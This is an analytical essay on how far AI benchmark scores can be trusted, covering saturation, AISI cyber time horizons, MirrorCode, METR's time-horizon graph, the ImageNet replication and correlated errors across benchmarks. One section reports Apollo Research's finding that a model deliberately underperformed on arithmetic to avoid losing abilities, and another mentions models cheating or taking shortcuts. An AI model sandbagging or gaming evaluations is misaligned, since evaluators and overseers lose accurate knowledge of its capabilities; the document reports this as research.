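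The order of the benchmarks changed little, so the index is better for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated. It also treats the best score so far as the maximum, so some of the 29 may have stagnated rather than saturated.

Older benchmarks and those with fewer items tended to be more saturated. Keeping the items private made no clear difference, but only four of the benchmarks did so. Some benchmarks take much longer to saturate than others. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, thinks that GPQA, published in late 2023, wasn't really saturated until about two years later. He adds that even a saturated benchmark is informative, because it shows that models can do that kind of task.

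### How models outgrew cybersecurity tests

Like METR, AISI estimates models' time horizons, but for cybersecurity tasks and with a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that two models had reached the limit of what its main set of tasks could measure. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Claude Mythos Preview passed all six every time. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the limit of 2.5 million tokens. These tasks can't show whether either model would start to fail at tasks that take an expert 15 hours or 100.

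AISI kept the token limit for its published trend even though it understates what models can do. Without the limit, success rates were too high to calculate a time horizon, and new results would have been less comparable with older ones. By July, AISI had used a different statistical method to estimate horizons at higher limits. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. If the longest task still took 12 hours, the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation.

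Public tests seem to have become too easy sooner. In *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, Constantin (2026) reports that David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said his AI agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. GPT-6 Astra scored much lower on a benchmark without historical vulnerabilities, which suggests that high scores on public tests may partly reflect memory. This is less of a concern with AISI's tasks, which are private.

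AISI also uses longer simulated attacks. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed one of these, The Last Ones, in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had previously solved, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI is now adding active defences to make its tests harder and more realistic.

### MirrorCode and weeks of work

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes a benchmark of the same name that Epoch and METR designed to test much longer work. The model has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its code, but it can read the documentation and run the original any number of times. Its version must produce exactly the same output on hundreds or thousands of tests, about a third of which are hidden from it. Programs come in almost any size, so the developers can add harder tasks as models improve.

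The budgets are far larger than the $1–10 per task that many software benchmarks allow. One attempt lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Epoch AI's public ranking now allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt.

Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics program of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch guesses that an engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks without AI. The best AI versions of gotree passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, which counts as a failure because the benchmark requires passing all of them. Even a benchmark with a generous budget can therefore understate how much of a task a model completed.

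Models had solved many of the early tasks before Epoch released MirrorCode, but Bogaart and colleagues gave the best score as 56% in early July 2026. Some of that score could come from memory, since the original programs are public. But models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed to rebuild some they had memorised. MirrorCode also gives the model an exact target, so success is weaker evidence about projects where someone first has to work out what the software should do.

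### Underperforming on purpose

Models can also lower their own scores. In December 2024, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse on arithmetic questions after reading that a high score would lead to the removal of some of its abilities. Apollo had planted this information, so the experiment shows that a model can underperform on purpose, but not that this has lowered ordinary benchmark scores. A model that recognises a test might also hold back, which would lower its score, or check its work more carefully than usual, which could raise it. Underperformance can't hide much ability when a model passes nearly every item, as Mythos Preview did on AISI's longest tasks.

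### Does understatement offset overstatement?

Errors that cancel out on average can still distort comparisons between models. Leaked answers can raise one model's score while a tight budget lowers another's. Suppose an older model and a newer one both score 70%, but leaked answers raised the older model's score by 8 points and a token limit lowered the newer one's by 8. The average error is zero, but the newer model would have scored 16 points higher than the older one without these errors.

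The errors can also affect different tasks. Token limits mostly stop models from finishing long tasks, while memorised answers help most where the answers are public. A model's average score could therefore be accurate even if the benchmark overstates its ability at familiar bug fixes and understates its ability at multi-day projects.

The error in a benchmark's scores can also change over time. AISI found that newer models generally gain more from a large budget than older ones, so a limit that had little effect on scores in 2024 may lower them considerably in 2026. Scores may also be too high while a benchmark's answers are spreading online, then stop showing progress once the best models approach 100%.

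A single score can be too high for one purpose and too low for another. In METR's study, SWE-bench Verified scores overstated how often maintainers would merge a model's first attempt, but they may have understated how many issues the model could fix if it had a chance to revise.

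## Can scores be trusted for ranking, for level and for pace?

The evidence that benchmark scores can be trusted is much better for ranking than for level or pace. Choosing between two models requires their scores to be in the right order. Deciding whether a model is good enough for a job also requires the score itself to be right. Judging whether AI progress is speeding up requires a scale on which ten points mean the same amount of progress at the bottom as at the top.

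### The ImageNet replication

The best-known test of rankings comes from image recognition. Throughout the 2010s, researchers competed to raise accuracy on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark of tiny pictures of things such as frogs and trucks. They tested on the same pictures year after year and kept the designs that scored best. Later models might therefore have become good at those particular pictures without getting much better at recognising objects.

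Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this by building new test sets. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website as the originals, uploaded at around the same time, and had workers on the same crowdsourcing platform check them under the original instructions. They then ran existing models on 10,000 of the new pictures. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the order of the models hardly changed, as a selection shows:

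| Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Chance can't explain the drop, since the margin of error with 10,000 pictures is only about one point. Tuning to the old pictures is an unlikely explanation too. The latest models had the most opportunity for it, so they should have dropped furthest, but they dropped slightly less than the others. The results lay close to a straight line:

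new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model that led another by 10 points on the old test therefore led by about 11 on the new one. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new pictures were slightly harder, although the team had tried to match the originals.

The models that changed places near the top had been only 0.4 points apart, and they tied on the new test. The replication is good evidence for the order of models several points apart, but not for the order of the top few.

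### Why benchmarks worked despite their faults

Moritz Hardt, one of the researchers who measured the effect of practice on MMLU and GSM8K, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, he writes that statisticians recommend locking a test set away, but machine-learning researchers put theirs online, where anyone could tune models against them for years. In theory this should have made the scores worthless, yet the field advanced largely by trying to raise them.

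Hardt's explanation is that model rankings carry over to new data even though scores don't. Popular models rank in much the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, and the ImageNet order carries over to many other datasets. In the most extreme test, researchers used noisy web data to build ImageNot, a dataset as unlike ImageNet as possible in everything but size. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

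A correct ranking is enough for research to advance. An engineer with two designs needs to know which one to keep, and a series of correct choices will produce better models even if every accuracy figure is ten points too high. The same holds for a whole field. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes how an eight-layer neural network started the deep learning boom in 2012 by easily beating the other programs on ImageNet.

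Hardt thinks rankings of language models are less dependable than ImageNet rankings. ImageNet came with its own training pictures, so competing designs could be trained on the same data. Developers of language models use huge collections of text that outsiders can't inspect, and one model may have been trained on far more questions like those in the test than another. Hardt compares ranking such models to choosing between a good student who hardly prepared for an exam and a weaker one who crammed.

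Grading is also getting harder as models overtake the people who evaluate them. Testers can use other models as graders, but these favour their own answers. Statistical methods can use a small number of human grades to correct this bias. But when the model being tested is at least as good as the grader, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human grades would.

### Giving every model the same preparation

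Hardt and his colleagues propose to correct for cramming with *train-before-test*, which gives every model the same practice before the test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did this in their experiments.

The procedure can also show why two benchmarks disagree. GSM8K and MathQA both consist of mathematics problems, but model rankings often differ substantially between related tasks like these, as *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports from earlier work. Equal preparation brings the rankings closer together, so some of the disagreement must come from unequal practice rather than differences in mathematical skill.

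The same paper replaces the practice material with a form of reinforcement learning that needs no separate training data. The rankings on GSM8K and MathQA again became more alike. The researchers also tried the method on GSM8K and a variant of it whose rankings already agreed, and the rankings still agreed afterwards. A method that added errors of its own would probably have disrupted that agreement.

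Ranking models after equal preparation suits someone who plans to train the chosen model further. Someone who will use a model as it comes may prefer the ordinary ranking, since they benefit from any practice the developer has already given it. Outsiders can't freely retrain most of the leading commercial models, so they can't easily correct the rankings that attract the most attention.

### When the order fails

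A ranking can be wrong when the errors in two models' scores differ by more than the models' capabilities do. Every model scored lower on the new ImageNet pictures by a similar amount, so their order stayed about the same. But a weaker model can rank higher if it was trained more for the benchmark or benefited more from cheating, and on a saturated benchmark noise can determine the order.

Combining benchmarks creates another problem, which Hardt compares to designing a voting system. Adding weak models to a popular collection of benchmarks can change the order of the strongest models. Suppose a leaderboard ranks models by their average place on five benchmarks. Model A beats model B on three of them and loses on two, so A's average place is 1.4 and B's is 1.6. Now someone adds model C, which comes last on the three benchmarks that A won and finishes between B and A on the other two. A's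 average place becomes 1.8 and B's stays at 1.6, so B now leads even though neither model has changed.

Averaging scores instead of ranks avoids this reversal. But a benchmark where scores range from 10% to 90% then influences the ranking far more than one where they range from 80% to 85%.

### Compass and certificate

Small changes to a test affect the level of scores much more than the ranking of models. Recht and colleagues found that they could recover the old ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate pictures. On a more lenient measure that allows five guesses per picture, the best model of 2018 scored 96% on the old test and 90% on the new one, close to the 89% that the best model of 2013 had scored on the old test. Small differences in how people selected the pictures had as much effect as about five years of research.

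Koyejo, a computer scientist at Stanford, uses the ImageNet result in *Compass and certificate* to explain why critics and defenders of benchmarks so rarely persuade each other. Koyejo thinks they have different uses in mind. A developer uses a benchmark as a compass, to see whether a change is an improvement, while a regulator or a hospital needs a certificate, meaning evidence that a system is fit for use. Since the 1960s, people who evaluate social programmes have called the first kind of evaluation *formative*, because it helps to improve a programme, and the second *summative*, because it judges whether the programme works.

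The two uses also differ in who a mistake harms. A developer who is misled by a score wastes a training run, while wrongly certifying a model on the basis of its score can harm users who had no part in the decision. Companies can run a pilot before they commit. Regulators often have to act after the harm or demand evidence in advance, and if they demand evidence, developers will optimise for whatever score the rule requires.

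Koyejo cites interviews with practitioners who had used benchmarks or decided against using them. All the interviewees used scores to compare models. Academics considered public benchmarks suitable for tracking research, while people in product development and policy often judged them inadequate for important decisions. METR drew much the same distinction in its study of software maintainers.

But the distinction doesn't settle the whole dispute, because some critics say that unequal practice or weak tests distort the rankings too. Koyejo accepts that such errors can mislead developers, and warns that "a magnetized compass sends a whole field up the wrong hill". Defenders also sometimes use scores for more than comparison. A company that advertises its model's score on graduate-level science questions is telling customers what the model can do.

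Many decisions also fall between the two uses. A business choosing between two models is an outsider making a final decision, but it may only need to know which is better. Koyejo allows for this by separating who acts on a score from whether they read it as a direction or a level. He is right that many arguments confuse these uses. But people who agree to discuss only ranking can still disagree about how often benchmarks rank models wrongly, and only evidence about particular flaws can settle that.

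Koyejo notes that certificates already exist in fields such as aviation and medical devices, but nobody has built a general one for AI systems that can do many things. Such a certificate would have to predict how a system behaves where people use it.

### Why equal gains in score aren't equal gains in capability

Even a benchmark that ranks every model correctly can give a false impression of how fast AI is improving. Suppose capability rises by one unit a year and scores follow the S-curve that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses.

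| Year | Capability minus difficulty | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 5% | |
| 2 | −2 | 12% | 7 |
| 3 | −1 | 27% | 15 |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 23 |
| 5 | 1 | 73% | 23 |
| 6 | 2 | 88% | 15 |
| 7 | 3 | 95% | 7 |

Actual progress was the same every year, but someone who saw only the scores would conclude that it surged until about year 5 and then faded.

A real benchmark's curve also depends on which items its designers happened to choose. If 60 of its 100 items need the same mathematical technique, a model that learns the technique could gain 60 points at once. With only five such items, the same improvement would add at most five points.

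### Do fitted scales have equal units?

The ECI addresses this problem by working backwards through the S-curve from scores to capability. It would recover the steady yearly steps from the scores in the table, but only because the example is built on that curve. Nobody knows the right curve for real models, and Ho and colleagues found that a straight line with cut-offs predicted scores just as well. On a straight line, the 23 points gained in year 4 represent about three times as much progress as the 7 gained in year 2, whereas on the S-curve they represent the same amount.

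Collecting more scores wouldn't settle which scale is right. Take the ECI's capability C, difficulty D and slope α, and define T = e^C and B = e^D. Then

σ(α(C − D)) = T^α / (T^α + B^α)

The two sides always predict the same scores, so no set of scores can show that C is a better measure of capability than T. But progress that is steady on C is exponential on T. If C rises through 1, 2, 3 and 4, T rises through about 2.7, 7.4, 20 and 55. Similarly, the designers of IQ tests decide that scores should follow a bell curve, so the scores can't show whether going from 85 to 100 is the same increase in intelligence as going from 130 to 145.

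The mix of benchmarks can also change as models improve. When developers introduced reasoning models in 2024, researchers were also publishing many new tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. An index that adds such tests may give more weight to what the newest models do best, and this shift in weight then looks like faster progress.

Some statements about pace avoid the problem of units. Recht and colleagues arrived at five years by finding an older model with a similar score and counting the years between the two, which doesn't require every point to be worth the same. Estimates of a sudden change in pace are also fairly robust. Stretching the scale smoothly multiplies the pace just before and just after the change by nearly the same factor, so if models suddenly start improving twice as fast, the ratio stays close to two. A speed-up spread over many months, though,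 can look much larger or smaller after stretching.

An important safety decision may now depend on such a measurement, because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic reaches this threshold when capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, provided that AI is a plausible cause. Citing an investigation by METR, Cotra believes Anthropic has already crossed it. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. He adds that Anthropic's pace on the ECI has also roughly doubled since October 2025.

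That doubling means little unless a point near the top of the ECI represents about as much progress as a point lower down. METR had evidence besides the index, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't judge how much the conclusion depends on the choice of scale.

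### Measuring capability in human time

METR's time horizon is an attempt to find a more natural unit. The ECI infers how hard a benchmark is from how well models do on it, while METR measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve of the form

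P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time people need for the task, β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. This is the ECI formula with log h in place of capability and log t in place of difficulty. The horizon h therefore corresponds to the exponential scale T, but it is measured in units of time, which have a meaning outside AI. A two-hour task is twice as long as a one-hour task, whereas ratios of ECI scores are not meaningful because the ECI has no natural zero.

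METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these estimates from 228 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity:

| Model | Time horizon (minutes) | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 170–729 |

METR later warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published an update with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

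GPT-5's time horizon was a little over two hours in METR's earlier tests. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on each two-hour task. It also doesn't mean that the model works unaided for two hours.

A model's time horizon, measured in minutes, is not necessarily proportional to its capability. If it were, the step from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3, released less than two months later, would equal all the progress in AI up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It is more believable to measure progress in doublings of the time horizon, which gives one doubling from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3 and about four from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On that scale, though, exponential growth in the time horizon is only linear growth in capability. METR's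 graph shows that the length of tasks that models can do is growing rapidly, but it can't show whether capability is growing exponentially.

Doubling the time a task takes humans may not always make it harder for AI by the same amount either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed the 228 tasks without assuming that it does. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

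### The case against the METR graph

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the underlying data are too poor to support any meaningful conclusion. METR didn't comment on the article before it appeared, but in its own publications it answers some of the objections and concedes others.

Witkin objects that models may have memorised some of the answers. Most of the tasks come from a collection called HCAST, and about a third of HCAST tasks have public solutions. He matched 35 groups of HCAST tasks to the ones METR used and found public solutions for 11 and public tasks for another 10. METR's FAQ doesn't cover this objection. METR does check runs for cheating, and for the 2026 version it removed 15 tasks and revised 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the grading had errors or the task was easy to cheat on.

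He also calls the tasks unrealistic. Software grades them, the environment changes only when the model changes it, and a single mistake is rarely fatal. In early 2025, METR rated its original tasks for messiness and found that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, though that result doesn't describe current models. METR agrees that its tasks are less messy than most paid work, and reports that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when software grades it. It also says it found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, though the time horizons differed.

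Witkin's most serious objection is to how METR measured the time humans take on its tasks. METR recruited mainly through its employees' professional networks and got about three successful attempts per task. It paid people by the hour, with a speed bonus only for the fastest, so most of them had little financial reason to hurry. On a few tasks from METR's own code, its engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than the people it had hired. METR accepts that its times are probably too long for an expert who knows the project, and says they are closer to what a new employee or freelancer would need.

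### Does the trend survive the objections?

METR's main defence is that errors in the human times matter much less for the trend than for the level. If the human times are all too long by a factor of ten, so are the horizons, but the doubling time doesn't change. A tenfold error is about 3.3 doublings. At METR's estimate of 131 days per doubling since 2023, correcting it would delay the date at which models reach any given horizon by about 14 months.

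Witkin replies that the errors may differ between short and long tasks. An expert can't save much time on a two-minute task but might save hours on a long one. Suppose the estimated horizon rises from 4 minutes to 256 in two years, which is six doublings, or one every four months. If the time estimates are right for the short tasks but four times too long for the long ones, the true rise is from 4 minutes to 64, which is four doublings, or one every six months.

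*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) supports METR on most of this. The re-analysis allowed for failed human attempts and for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the re-analysis couldn't test whether METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks, a bias that might change the doubling time.

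The choice of tasks has a larger effect. When METR switched to the 228 tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because the older models did worse on the new set and the newest did better. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest, so the times that mattered most for the strongest models were the least certain.

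A steady trend on METR's tasks might still be a poor guide to other work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures from inside OpenAI and Google, all for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the extrapolated horizons from ECI scores, so they aren't METR's measurements. METR also expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work, so a large gap doesn't contradict its results. Naam also claims that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October. That claim is more damaging because it concerns the pace, though four months is a short period.

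METR's November update included some tasks that software can't easily grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that models are still weak at some tasks that require judgement, but a test can't measure how quickly models are improving if every attempt fails.

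## Are benchmark flaws idiosyncratic or systematic?

Most objections to METR's graph concern METR's own tasks. Someone who believes in the trend can reply that dozens of other benchmarks, with different faults, also show rapid progress. That reply depends on the faults of different benchmarks being unrelated. Some are, but others have common causes, and a few of those causes help certain models more than others.

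### The argument that errors cancel

The case for trusting a large collection of benchmarks can be set out in steps:

1. Each benchmark has faults of its own.
2. The faults of different benchmarks are unrelated.
3. Many benchmarks show the same trend.
4. Therefore, the trend is real.

Kearns makes a similar argument about mathematical ability. Researchers would struggle to measure it with only one benchmark, but they have many, so they should be able to improve their estimates "simply by the law of large numbers". According to this law, the average of many independent measurements approaches a fixed value as their number grows. Kearns builds a statistical model to separate ability from error rather than relying on a plain average.

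Audits and score comparisons provide good evidence that benchmarks have faults and that they show similar trends. The claim that the faults are unrelated is much less certain, and even if it is true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. Suppose 20 benchmarks leak into training data through 20 unrelated accidents, each of which raises scores. Averaging evens out the difference between large and small leaks, but the result is still too high by the average amount the leaks add. Errors cancel only if they are unrelated and push scores up about as much as down.

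A claim about a trend needs a little less than this, because an error that stays constant doesn't change the trend. If leaks add five points to the average score in both 2024 and 2026, the measured rise is accurate. If they add five points in 2024 and nine in 2026, four points of the measured rise come from leaks.

### How much are 20 benchmarks worth?

Commenters on online forums have raised the common-sense objection that 20 benchmarks showing the same trend might amount to only about three data points. A standard formula shows when this would be true.

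Suppose the errors on n benchmarks each have variance σ², and the errors on any two benchmarks have correlation r. The variance of their average contains n terms of size σ² and n(n − 1) terms of size rσ², all divided by n²:

variance of the average error = σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n

The average of m independent benchmarks would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent benchmarks that would be equally precise:

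m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation between errors (r) | 20 benchmarks are worth | 100 benchmarks are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100 | none |
| 0.05 | 10.3 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

The forum objection is therefore right if r is about 0.3, since another 80 benchmarks would add almost nothing because the number cannot exceed 1/r. Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied this problem for information sources in general in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and found that the upper limits "tend to be remarkably low".

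If a single benchmark is typically off by 8 points, the average of 20 benchmarks is typically off by 1.8 points when their errors are independent, and by 4.6 points when each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.3.

The formula leaves out any error that is the same for every model on every benchmark. Correlation measures how errors vary together from model to model, and a constant doesn't vary. If all 20 benchmarks overstate all models by 5 points, r could be zero and the formula would count 20 independent benchmarks, but the average would still be 5 points too high. Adding a constant bias B to the calculation gives

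average squared error = B² + σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n

With B = 5, σ = 8 and r = 0, the typical error is 5.3 points with 20 benchmarks and 5.0 points with 1,000.

### Correlated scores and correlated errors

Researchers can't measure r directly, because calculating an error requires knowing the model's true capability. They can measure only how strongly the scores correlate. That correlation can't replace r in the formula, because scores also correlate when they measure the same ability accurately.

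For example, suppose that differences in capability account for 70% of the variance in scores on each benchmark, and unrelated errors account for the other 30%. Any two benchmarks then have a correlation of 0.7. Now suppose that capability accounts for only 50%, a distortion shared by all the benchmarks but unrelated to capability accounts for 20%, and unrelated errors again account for 30%. The correlation is still 0.7, so the scores alone can't show which case is true. But r, the correlation between errors, is zero in the first case and 0.4 (20/50) in the second, so 20 benchmarks are as informative as 20 benchmarks with unrelated errors in the first case, but only 2.3 in the second.

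This matters for several recent studies that count how many independent things benchmarks measure. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, use a quantity called *effective dimensionality*. They split the variation in scores into principal components and calculate

effective dimensionality = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

where p₁ is the first component's share of the variance, p₂ is the second's, and so on. Six unrelated benchmarks would score 6, and six identical ones would score 1. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which combined six benchmarks, the first component has a share of 75.6%, and the result is 1.7.

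Other collections are similar. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) started with the least typical of 54 benchmarks for AI agents and added others one at a time, always choosing the one that overlapped least with those already picked. Once 12 had been picked, every remaining benchmark had a correlation of at least 0.7 with at least one of them. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) concludes that low dimensionality is a property of language-model evaluation as a whole.

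None of these numbers is the m in the formula above. Six accurate thermometers in one room would have an effective dimensionality close to 1, and so would six thermometers with the same calibration fault. But the studies show that averages can count the same thing twice. Two benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard, BBH and MMLU-Pro, had a correlation of 0.96, so whatever they both measured, including any shared error, got double weight. When Sha and Zhao varied the benchmarks' weights at random, a different model came first 38% of the time. The model that led with equal weights ranked 441st out of 4,576 on MATH, one of the six benchmarks.

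### A field that can measure its errors

Climate scientists face the same problem, but they can compare their models with observations. They often average the results of many models, hoping the errors will cancel. Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, tested this with 24 models that simulated the climate of 1979–1999. They mapped each model's errors by subtracting the observed values of 35 quantities, such as rainfall and surface temperature, from the simulated ones.

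The maps looked alike. For rainfall, even the least typical model's errors correlated at 0.52 with the average errors of all 24 models. Pennell and Reichler applied the formula Sha and Zhao had used to errors instead of scores, and found that the 24 models were worth only three or four independent ones. When they removed the errors common to all the models before applying the formula, the number rose to about 7.5, or 9 by another method. They estimated that a 25th model would add 1 to 1.5% to the information, compared with about 4% if the models were independent.

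Even three or four may be too high. If 24 models had errors with a correlation of 0.5, the formula for effective dimensionality would give 3.6, while the formula for the precision of an average would give 1.9.

The climate models overlap for reasons that benchmark builders would recognise. Modellers use similar methods and resolutions, and some share code. Nine pairs of models still had significantly correlated errors after the common pattern was removed, and these pairs came from the same research centre or shared parts of their code. This shows that two dozen careful teams can produce far fewer than two dozen independent results, although it doesn't show that errors are equally correlated across benchmarks.

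### Four kinds of distortion

Whether a distortion is shared across benchmarks matters a great deal, but so does whether it is shared across models. Combining the two questions gives four cases. In symbols, the error in model i's score on benchmark j is

error = m + bⱼ + aᵢ + uᵢⱼ

Here m is the same for all models and benchmarks, bⱼ affects all models on one benchmark, aᵢ affects one model on all benchmarks, and uᵢⱼ affects one model on one benchmark.

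| Distortion | Example | Ranking on one benchmark | Level on one benchmark | Average of many benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One benchmark, all models (b) | Tests that reject correct answers | Survives | Wrong | Nearly right |
| One benchmark, some models (u) | Answers that leaked into one developer's data | Can be wrong | Wrong for those models | Nearly right |
| Many benchmarks, all models (m) | A preference for tasks that software can grade | Survives | Wrong | Right order, wrong level |
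| Many benchmarks, some models (a) | A model that takes shortcuts wherever it can | Can be wrong | Wrong for those models | Order and level can both be wrong |

Suppose model A would score 60% and model B 55% on flawless versions of each of 20 benchmarks. If bad tests on one benchmark lower both models' scores by 8 points, A still leads on it, and both averages fall by only 0.4 points. If B has memorised answers worth 8 points on one benchmark, B leads there, 63% to 60%, but its average rises only to 55.4%. If all 20 benchmarks are too easy and raise both models' scores by 8 points, the averages are 68% and 63%, so the ranking is right but the scores are too high. If B gains 8 points on every benchmark by cheating, it leads A on all 20, and adding more benchmarks of the same kind won't reveal the mistake.

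The Epoch Capabilities Index handles an error that affects every model on a benchmark even better than an average does. If bad tests lower every model's score on one benchmark, the method estimates that the benchmark is more difficult, and the models' capability estimates hardly change. The index can't correct for a flaw that raises one model's scores on every benchmark, because the effect looks the same as higher capability.

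Real distortions fall between these cases. Strict tests, for example, lower the scores of strong models more than those of weak ones, which would have failed many of the items anyway. A distortion can also be shared by all of this year's models but not by older ones. In Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' study, most of the newer models' lead came from practice. If all developers adopt such practice at about the same time, comparisons between rivals can remain fair while the trend over the years becomes too steep. That is a problem for the argument that errors cancel, because that argument draws a conclusion about the trend.

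### Tasks that are easy to grade

The most widespread shared cause of benchmark flaws is probably that designers need tasks they can grade quickly. Software can grade thousands of attempts overnight using a hidden test suite or an answer key, whereas an experienced programmer may need an hour to review one patch. Designers therefore tend to choose tasks with clear instructions and a result that software can check.

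To keep the work manageable, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, a study of benchmark quality, excluded benchmarks that weren't public or that needed human graders or multi-turn conversations. These choices were reasonable, but they mean that the 56 remaining benchmarks can't show how models would compare on the kinds of work left out.

The same study found that the way a benchmark is graded affects its results. It tested whether benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests) ranked models more similarly if they shared a subject or a format. The formats were multiple choice, free answers matched to a key, and free answers judged by a language model. Sharing either a subject or a format went with higher correlations, but the effect of format was twice as large (0.275 against 0.138). When the researchers distinguished only between benchmarks judged by a language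 model and all others, the effect of format rose to 0.526 and sharing a subject no longer went with higher correlations.

This is the most direct evidence that benchmarks share something other than the ability they are named after. It is less clear how much of what they share is error. Judges may share preferences, such as for a certain style of answer, but writing a good free answer may also be a skill that multiple-choice questions don't test. The researchers also didn't remove general ability before comparing the benchmarks.

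Favoring gradable tasks should make models look more useful than they are, because real work often lacks clear instructions and an automatic check. The 24-point gap between SWE-bench Verified scores and maintainers' decisions roughly indicates the size of this effect for one kind of work. The overstatement affects all models to some extent, so rankings should mostly stay the same, although GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed the tests almost equally often and differed in code quality.

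### Common sources

Benchmarks built from the same kind of material can have the same faults. OpenAI attributes many of the problems in SWE-Bench Pro, and similar ones in SWE-bench Verified, to the GitHub issues and pull requests used to build both benchmarks. Programmers wrote these for each other, often in the middle of long discussions, so the description, the final code and the tests don't always fit together as a self-contained task. A different team built SWE-Bench Pro from different projects, but this didn't prevent the problems because the team used the same kind of source.

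Reuse also spreads faults in other areas. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, cites a study of prominent computer vision papers in which more than 70% of the benchmark datasets were borrowed from other domains. Researchers in most areas were also concentrating on fewer and fewer datasets, and the dominant ones came from a handful of elite institutions.

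Sources shared between benchmarks seem less of a threat to a broad average than the preference for gradable tasks. A fault in pull requests can't affect a set of chemistry questions, and the faults in the two SWE benchmarks didn't all push scores in the same direction, since some tests were too strict and others too weak. There is also a fairly clear remedy, which is to write tasks specifically for testing models, and OpenAI now hopes that experienced developers will do this.

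### Commercial incentives

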